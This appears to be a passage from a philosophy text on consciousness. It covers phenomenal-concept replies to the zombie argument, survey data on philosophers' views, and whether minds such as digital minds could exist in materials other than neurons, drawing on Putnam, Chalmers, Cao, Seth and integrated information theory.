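Brian Loar suggested in 1990 that a concept of an experience is a recognitional concept. Someone who often walks in the desert may learn to recognise a certain cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither could work out by reasoning alone that the two concepts refer to the same kind of plant. The walker recognises the cactus by a further property, its appearance, but Loar thought that we recognise a pain by the pain itself. If so, we don't need a further, possibly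 nonphysical property to pick out the pain. The apparent need for such a property was the difficulty that Max Black raised for Smart.

Papineau compares concepts of experience with quotation marks. A quoted word appears inside its own name, and he thinks that an experience can similarly appear inside the thought "that state: …". Balog (2012) defends a similar view in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, arguing that when someone attends to her present pain and thinks about it, the pain is literally part of the thought. What a thought is made of doesn't usually determine what it refers to. A thought about water needs a suitable connection with water, but it needn't contain any. On Balog's account, though, a thought about your own present pain refers to pain because it contains that pain.

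This would explain why zombies are conceivable even if materialism is true. A thought about pain that works in this way doesn't describe pain as having a certain physical make-up or causal role. So we can't deduce from a physical description that someone is in pain, and we can conceive of the physical facts without the pain, whether or not the pain is a brain state.

Perry's version compares concepts of experience with words like "now". Someone who knew every physical fact about the history of the world might still not know that it is eight o'clock now, but nobody concludes that the present time is nonphysical. Chalmers has a good reply. A historian who knows all the physical facts will know what time it was for that person, but someone who knows every physical fact about Mary may be as ignorant as she is of what it will be like for her to see red.

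Chalmers poses one dilemma for all these versions. Let C be the claim that our concepts of experience have whatever special features the materialist proposes. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves for whom C is false, or we can't.

If we can, then physics doesn't explain C any better than it explains consciousness. The materialist has only moved the gap from our experiences to our concepts of them. If we can't, then C must be true of zombies as well. But zombies aren't in our position with regard to consciousness, because they are wrong to say they are conscious and we are right. So C can't explain our position. Chalmers concludes that no account of our concepts can be both physically explicable and strong enough to explain our position.

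Murillo-Lara objects to the second half of the dilemma. Zombies don't share our position because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our position requires having all our psychological attributes, comparing ourselves with zombies doesn't test whether C explains what the materialist wants it to explain.

Balog replies more generally that the dilemma gives no reason to reject the strategy beyond those in the original zombie argument. On her account, a thought about pain contains a pain, so we can conceive of a physical duplicate whose thought contains the same brain state but no pain. That seems to put her in the first half of the dilemma. But she can say that this is the same gap as in the zombie argument, and that she has already explained why we can conceive of the brain state without the pain.

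She also uses the zombie argument's own principle against it. If it is true that whatever is conceivable is possible, we should be able to know this by reasoning alone. But the materialist has given a coherent account of how zombies might be conceivable but impossible. So we can conceive of the principle being false, which we couldn't do if reasoning alone could establish it.

A dualist can answer that the account isn't coherent, just as an analytic functionalist says about zombies. Balog accepts this symmetry, in that the zombie argument gives materialists no compelling reason to give up materialism, and the materialist's theory of concepts gives dualists no compelling reason to give up the argument. If she is right, we have to decide between materialism and dualism on other grounds, such as simplicity and whether mental states have physical effects.

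That seems a fair assessment, and it means Kripke and Chalmers haven't refuted materialism about how experiences feel. But the materialist's defence doesn't explain the pairing of arrangements with feelings. If concepts of experience work as Balog says, creatures with arrangement 3 couldn't deduce how they feel from their physical make-up, whether they feel hunger or an itch. Her account would fit assignment A and the other 80 equally well.

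### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of professional philosophers from late 2020. Of the 7,685 people invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Each percentage is the share of respondents who accept or lean towards an answer, leaving out those who skipped the question or didn't know the subject well enough.

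| Zombies are … | Per cent |
|---|---|
| inconceivable | 16.4 |
| conceivable but not possible | 36.5 |
| possible | 24.4 |
| other answers | 22.5 |

About three in five therefore accept that zombies are conceivable, and about three in five of those deny that they are possible. So more respondents reject the zombie argument at its second premise than at its first. On the more general question about the mind, 51.9 per cent favoured physicalism and 32.1 per cent rejected it.

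Fewer people answered an additional question about consciousness. Functionalism was the most popular view, with 33.0 per cent, followed by dualism with 22.0 and the identity theory with 13.3. Another 7.5 per cent chose panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, and 4.5 per cent chose eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists. On a separate question, 62.4 per cent said there is a hard problem of consciousness (roughly, the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all), and 29.8 per cent said there isn't.

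The survey figures show that many philosophers accept a hard problem while rejecting dualism. Even if every dualist and panpsychist surveyed believed in the hard problem, they would make up only about half of those who do. The people who chose to respond may not be typical, though, and a majority among philosophers isn't the same kind of evidence as an experiment.

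## Whether a mind could be made of another material

If thirst has one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses, then more than one kind of arrangement can realise it, but it doesn't follow that any material can. We can make a door out of wood or steel, but not out of smoke. A defender of substrate independence will answer that smoke can't hold the organisation of a door, and that he claimed only that any material with the right organisation will do. So we need to ask which materials can have the organisation of a mind, and whether having it is enough.

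Putnam's argument about the octopus doesn't settle either question. In assignment A, arrangements 1 and 2 both bring thirst, but we can't infer anything from this about an unexamined fifth arrangement in another material. The actual candidates for multiple realisation are also a narrow sample. The rewired ferrets, the lobsters and the bees all have nervous systems made of living cells, so even if every case is genuine, none is direct evidence about silicon.

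*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) uses "substrate flexibility" for the more modest claim that minds could exist in some but not necessarily all materials other than carbon-based living tissue. For a computer to be conscious, silicon would have to be one of these materials.

### What computational functionalism needs

If a heart is whatever pumps blood, it can be made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Functionalists likewise define pain by its role, but that role need not be computational. A functionalist could hold that it includes changing the body's hormones, which a machine that only processes data wouldn't do. Computational functionalists make the narrower claim that the relevant roles are computational, like those of the states in Putnam's machine tables.

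Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, separate three further claims on which this view relies:

1. A computer could in principle calculate whatever the brain does that matters for the mind.
2. It could do so on hardware that someone could actually build.
3. The resulting simulation would keep whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The first claim needs the thesis that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes symbols according to fixed rules, could simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. This is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which people often cite in the claim's defence. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that some step-by-step procedure can compute. It is a mathematical thesis and leaves open whether the brain works by such procedures. Gualtiero Piccinini calls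 inferring that the brain does so from the thesis the "Church–Turing fallacy".

Roger Penrose denies that a computer could simulate the brain, because he thinks consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer could calculate. He connects these processes with quantum gravity. Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose's theory requires would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain. The relevant neural activity takes at least 10⁻³ seconds, ten billion times longer. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but most scientists treat the brain as a system that a computer could in principle simulate.

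The second claim could fail even if the first is true. The resources an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system grow exponentially with the number of particles. If the brain relied on quantum effects, we might know exactly how to simulate it but never be able to build a big enough machine.

The third claim raises the familiar objection that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. A computer that simulates a thirsty animal stores a number for the concentration of the blood, but nothing in the computer is short of water. The simulation may keep everything that matters if thirst consists of certain signals affecting one another, but it leaves something out if thirst consists of regulating a real body.

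Together, the three claims show only that a computer could have the right organisation. To conclude that it would feel anything, we also need the functionalist's claim that this organisation is enough for feeling.

The possibility of digital minds also doesn't depend entirely on computational functionalism. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that someone could think the mind is a computation but one that must be analogue, using continuous quantities that a digital computer can only approximate. Someone else could reject computational functionalism and still think that a digital machine would be conscious if its hardware had the right structure.

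### Putnam's rock

If the right computation is enough for a mind, we need to know which physical things carry out which computations. Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument and replies to it.

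A finite-state automaton is the kind of machine that a machine table describes. Putnam's example has no inputs and simply alternates between two states, so over seven minutes it goes through the sequence ABABABA. Now consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because changing radiation reaches it from outside all the time. Let s₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on. We can then define two broader states:

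a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through the sequence abababa. If we match a with A and b with B, the rock has done what the automaton does. We could match the rock with any other automaton by grouping the minutes differently. So if running some automaton is enough to have a mind, the rock has a mind.

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock only with a single run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, a system in any state that matches A must be one that *would* go into a state that matches B, however it reached the first state. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b. An automaton may also have rules that it doesn't use on a particular run, such as "C is followed by D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to these. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are artificial groupings,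 because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and artificial states that would rule out such groupings.

Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. It also contains a dial, meaning a part, such as a mark on the surface, that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. We can match the first setting of the dial with one run of the automaton, the second with a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until we have covered every state. The rock then satisfies all the "would" statements, so it does implement the automaton.

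He concludes that automata of this kind are too simple to describe a mind. Because they take no inputs, they can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if something else had happened.

Adding inputs and outputs only partly solves the problem. Imagine a machine that answers "0" to every number, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then answers "0" either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, we can match its states with those of the second. It would then count as testing for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

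Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation by the states of many parts. Each overall state is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rules specify how the next state of each part depends on the present states of the others and on the inputs. A physical system implements the computation only if each item on the list corresponds to a separate region of the system, and these regions affect one another as the rules require. A brain has billions of parts that interact in complicated ways. The parts of a rock, or of almost anything else, would not interact in the same ways.

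This is a good answer to Putnam, but it works only if we can say what counts as a part. Derek Shiller argues that if we may divide a system into parts however we like, even a bucket of water could briefly match the organisation of a brain. He would require parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add a similar requirement about states. If we treat several physical states as one computational state, the grouping must make a real difference to how the system responds to disturbances. These proposals bring back something like the distinction between natural and artificial groupings that Chalmers hoped to avoid.

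Tim Maudlin raised a further difficulty for computational functionalism. Suppose we block a connection in someone's brain that is inactive and would have stayed inactive anyway. This changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, and so changes which computation it implements. But it is hard to believe that it changes how the person feels now. Defenders of computational functionalism have to explain why activity that would have occurred only in other circumstances should matter to a present feeling.

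### Replacing neurons one at a time

Block doubted that the nation of China would feel anything if it were organised like a brain. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that we should believe it would, as would anything else with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain. He does this by imagining a brain being changed into a different material in very small steps.

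Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip. The chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did and sends the same signals in response. The surgeons then replace your other neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon. At every stage the parts affect one another as before, so you behave as before. Chalmers calls the final system Robot. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Robot feels nothing.

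Your experience must then have disappeared somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron made the difference between a full range of experience and none. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, since the fundamental laws we know of don't contain sudden jumps like that.

The alternative is that your experience faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only a dull pink and feels only the mildest twinge. He is thinking as clearly as you are, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can't find out. Some people are badly wrong about their experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, but unlike Joe's, their reasoning is impaired. Experience also fades when we fall asleep, but then our abilities fade with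 it. Chalmers concludes that it is much more reasonable to think that Joe's experience never faded, and that Robot is conscious too.

John Searle described a different outcome. As chips replace your neurons, you find that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice reporting that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could correspond to this new horror, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did. If you could have a new belief without any change in how your brain works, then how your brain works would not determine what you believe.

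At most, this argument shows that Robot has experiences of some kind. Robot might still see blue where you see red. Chalmers answers with a second thought experiment, in which the experiences would "dance". If the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series, there must be two stages that differ by no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences, since nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Suppose surgeons put the silicon version of that tenth into your head as a backup circuit, with a switch. When they flip the switch, the apple in front of you looks blue instead of red, and when they flip it back, it looks red again. But your organisation is the same either way, so you notice nothing, even if you are paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes.

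He admits that the argument leaves a few gaps. It doesn't exclude a very slight difference, such as one between two neighbouring shades of red, because nobody would expect you to notice it.

Block objected that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on its material, your experience would change as the chips went in, but it could do so without your noticing. In well-known experiments, people fail to notice large changes in front of them. But they usually miss the change because they are attending to something else, whereas in Chalmers's case you are watching for it.

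A more serious problem is that the experiment couldn't provide evidence. Chalmers says there would be no point in performing it, because we already know that the person would report no change. He also says that this report would be hard to dispute. But the person would report no change whether or not the experience had changed, because the chips would produce the same words. So the argument depends on our finding it implausible that a clear-thinking person could be so wrong about his own experience. I do find it implausible, but our confidence that such people are usually right comes from people with ordinary brains, and to accept the argument we have to extend that confidence to a person whose brain is half silicon.

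Chalmers concludes that, given the laws of nature, any two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experience. He calls this organisational invariance. He doesn't claim that it holds in every possible world, so it is consistent with his view that zombies are possible.

Organisational invariance is a supervenience claim, with organisation in place of the whole physical make-up. Suppose we list four organisations in our table instead of four arrangements. If the principle is true, creatures with organisation 3 all have the same capacity, whatever they are made of. But there are still 81 ways to fill in the table, and Chalmers agrees that we don't yet know which organisation brings which experience. If a law of nature connects organisation with experience and nothing explains that law, Chalmers has shortened the table by leaving out materials, but its entries still have no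 explanation.

### Whether a chip could do what a neuron does

The thought experiment assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. Chalmers answers that his principle of organisational invariance doesn't depend on this. If silicon can't do what a neuron does, then no silicon system has your organisation, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still deny that any computer will ever be conscious.

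There are reasons to doubt that silicon chips could replace neurons. Thirst depends on cells that sample the blood, so chips replacing them would need to measure its concentration. That seems manageable, but neurons also affect one another in ways that are harder to copy. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, not just across synapses. A silicon brain would have to detect it, or some substitute, at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so we can't neatly separate their signalling from what they do to stay alive.

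Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, uses facts like these to argue that Putnam's bet on multiple realisation was much worse than it looked. The functions of a part limit what it can consist of. If all we ask of a heart is that it pumps blood, then muscle, plastic and titanium will all do. If we also ask it to grow with the child and repair itself, plastic and titanium no longer qualify. In general, if M(R) is the set of materials that can play role R, then adding a further requirement R′ can never add a material:

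M(R and R′) ⊆ M(R)

The set of suitable materials usually shrinks, though it may stay the same. Cao thinks the brain has so many entangled functions that few other materials could perform them all. Evolution built new functions on top of old ones, and a single substance often serves several purposes at once.

She also answers people who think that problem-solving must be possible in any material. A chess computer can show its move on a screen, announce it aloud or push a piece across the board, and these all count as the same move because we can translate between them. This shows that the answer can take many forms, but it doesn't show that the process of finding the answer can take many forms too.

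How much this matters depends on how detailed the role of a mental state is, a question that also caused trouble for machine tables. If every effect of nitric oxide belongs to the role of thirst, thirst is probably possible only in something very like an animal's brain. If the role is only to prompt drinking when the blood is concentrated and end it at the right time, a fairly simple machine might fill it. Cao accepts something like this. She has doubts about the mind as a whole, but is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow capacities in restricted conditions.

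Chalmers's argument is about what the laws of nature allow, so replying that we should just imagine a chip that does everything a neuron does changes the question. Seth objects that we can't learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws may exclude. This is fair, though nobody has shown that the laws exclude such a chip. They may only make it very difficult to build.

### Two ways for a material to matter

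Cao and Block both doubt that today's computers are made of the right material, but for different reasons. Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that Cao thinks biological material is necessary because nothing else can perform the required functions. Block thinks it contributes something beyond any function. So if something non-biological performed all the functions, Cao could accept that it had a mind, but Block would deny that it was conscious.

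Cao gives the example of a green duplicate of your brain, which is probably impossible because there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything the brain does. But the brain's pinkish-grey colour has nothing to do with how it works, so it would be a mistake to conclude that consciousness depends on not being green. Similarly, even if every possible mind contained carbon, carbon might not matter in itself.

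Campero and colleagues make the same distinction about carbon. Carbon may be a better material for building an organism because it forms stronger bonds and burns to a gas, whereas a silicon copy of a person, living in air like ours, would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. It is a different claim that a perfect silicon copy would feel nothing because it lacks carbon's inner nature. They think this claim fits better with panpsychism than with the biological view.

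Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological features that computers lack. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel says it often isn't clear which feature they have in mind, or why it should matter. He sorts them into two groups. Some think computers can't achieve a certain kind or degree of functioning. Others think a computer might function just as we do in every way that seems relevant to consciousness and still feel nothing.

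Searle's view seems to belong to the second group. According to *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda 1985), Searle said that a machine could copy the brain's whole pattern of neuron firing and still miss "what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties". But this doesn't identify the properties. If they are powers to affect other neurons, a good enough chip would have them. If they are powers to produce consciousness, citing them doesn't explain why brains are conscious, just as citing opium's "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why it causes sleep.

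Seth thinks that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. His reasons are closer to Cao's, because he stresses how hard it is to separate what brains do from what they are. He also thinks that some brain functions may not be computations. For example, continuous electromagnetic fields or the exact timing of signals may matter, whereas a Turing machine's computation depends only on the order of its steps. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, a machine could have them without being alive, and Seth has given a reason to doubt that ordinary computers are conscious, but not to think that only organisms can be.

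Thirst is a favourable case for Seth's view. A living thing has to keep its water in balance or die, so we can see why it would need a state that does what thirst does, and why a computer wouldn't. But we can't yet see why only a living thing could *feel* thirsty, or why keeping alive should feel like anything. Plants also regulate their water, and most of us don't suppose they feel thirst.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, start from the idealist view that experience is fundamental. They hold that a conscious subject necessarily appears in the physical world as a living, self-maintaining body, and conclude that no AI system is conscious. Their view removes the need to explain how matter produces experience. But it largely assumes that living bodies, and not computers, are how subjects appear, and a functionalist would dispute that assumption.

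### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubting that computers are conscious. According to this theory, consciousness depends on a physical system's causal power over itself, meaning how the states of its parts constrain one another. Kanai and Ma report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues about stored-program computers, the usual kind, which keep their instructions in memory. If the theory is right, such a computer can be functionally equivalent to another logic circuit without having the same experience. Its steps correspond to the circuit's, but its processor and memory don't affect one another the way the circuit's parts do.

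The objection is to how the computer is built, not to silicon. A proponent of integrated information theory might accept that your brain would still be conscious after surgeons had replaced each neuron with a separate chip, provided that the chips affected one another just as the neurons had. Chalmers goes further and imagines tiny people in place of the chips, who gradually take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps track of the other parts in written notes. He thinks this system would have your experiences too, though the person doing the work wouldn't share them. Integrated information theorists have to disagree, because one person with written notes doesn't have the physical structure of a brain. They must then accept that experience can fade or change while behaviour stays the same.

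The theory is more specific than biological naturalism about which experience goes with which arrangement. Its supporters identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects, and they try to match features of the experience with features of the structure. If they succeeded, they could explain why one arrangement comes with hunger and another with an itch. But Levine could still ask why having such a structure feels like anything, and they would have to answer, as identity theorists do, that the structure and the experience are the same thing.

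### What a critic has to supply

Kanai and Ma argue that calling a simulated brain only a simulation doesn't show that it isn't conscious. We call something a simulation because of how we use it, and our use presumably doesn't determine whether it is conscious. They argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then anything that really has that organisation is conscious, even if someone built it as a simulation. A critic therefore has to identify some structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. Kanai and Ma don't claim that present computers have the right structure, or that every theory on which the material matters is false.

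Schwitzgebel makes a similar demand of biological naturalists in the second group. Two beings might both learn, talk about themselves, cooperate with others and make long-term plans. He allows that one might be conscious and the other not, but he thinks anyone who claims such a difference has to argue for it.

Cao can meet this demand, because she can point to what nitric oxide does and ask what would do it instead. Her view explains why the role goes with a certain material. She therefore denies that it is "a brute identity theory", though it may agree with one about which actual creatures have minds. Her view doesn't explain why the role goes with a feeling, and she doesn't claim that it does.

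Block's view has more difficulty here. He points out that every system we are sure is conscious processes information by turning electrical signals into chemical signals and back, and says we would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. That is a good reason for caution, but these systems share many other features, such as being alive and having grown from single cells. Unless someone can say what the chemical signals contribute to experience, their connection with it is as brute as the dualist's laws.

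The functionalist isn't in a much better position. Every creature we are sure is conscious has both the organisation and the biological material, so what we know about these creatures doesn't settle whether organisation is enough. A critic can fairly ask the functionalist what the organisation contributes to the feeling. If he defines the feeling by its role, as Lewis did, he has an answer, but his critics reject it. If he follows Chalmers, he has only a law connecting the organisation to the feeling. The demand for an explanation is a reason to reject vague appeals to biology, but it isn't evidence that silicon with the same organisation would be conscious.

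### What experts thought in 2025

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that digital minds are possible in principle. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. Eighteen participants researched digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 claimed no specific expertise.

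| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% | 86.4% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% | 70.7% |

The figures are participants' probability estimates, not the shares who said yes. Sixty-six people answered each question. The most common answer to the first was 100 per cent, and only eight people gave a probability below 50 per cent on the second. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning.

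Their reasons were mostly the ones philosophers give. Supporters said the brain is special because of how it functions, and some cited the thought experiment in which neurons are gradually replaced. Sceptics doubted that computation is enough for experience, or thought that experience might need a biological basis.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously, since they found participants partly through groups that study the subject. Some participants who agreed may also have meant different things. At least one complained that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the laws of nature. Cao could accept that a silicon mind is logically possible and still doubt that anyone could build one in our world.
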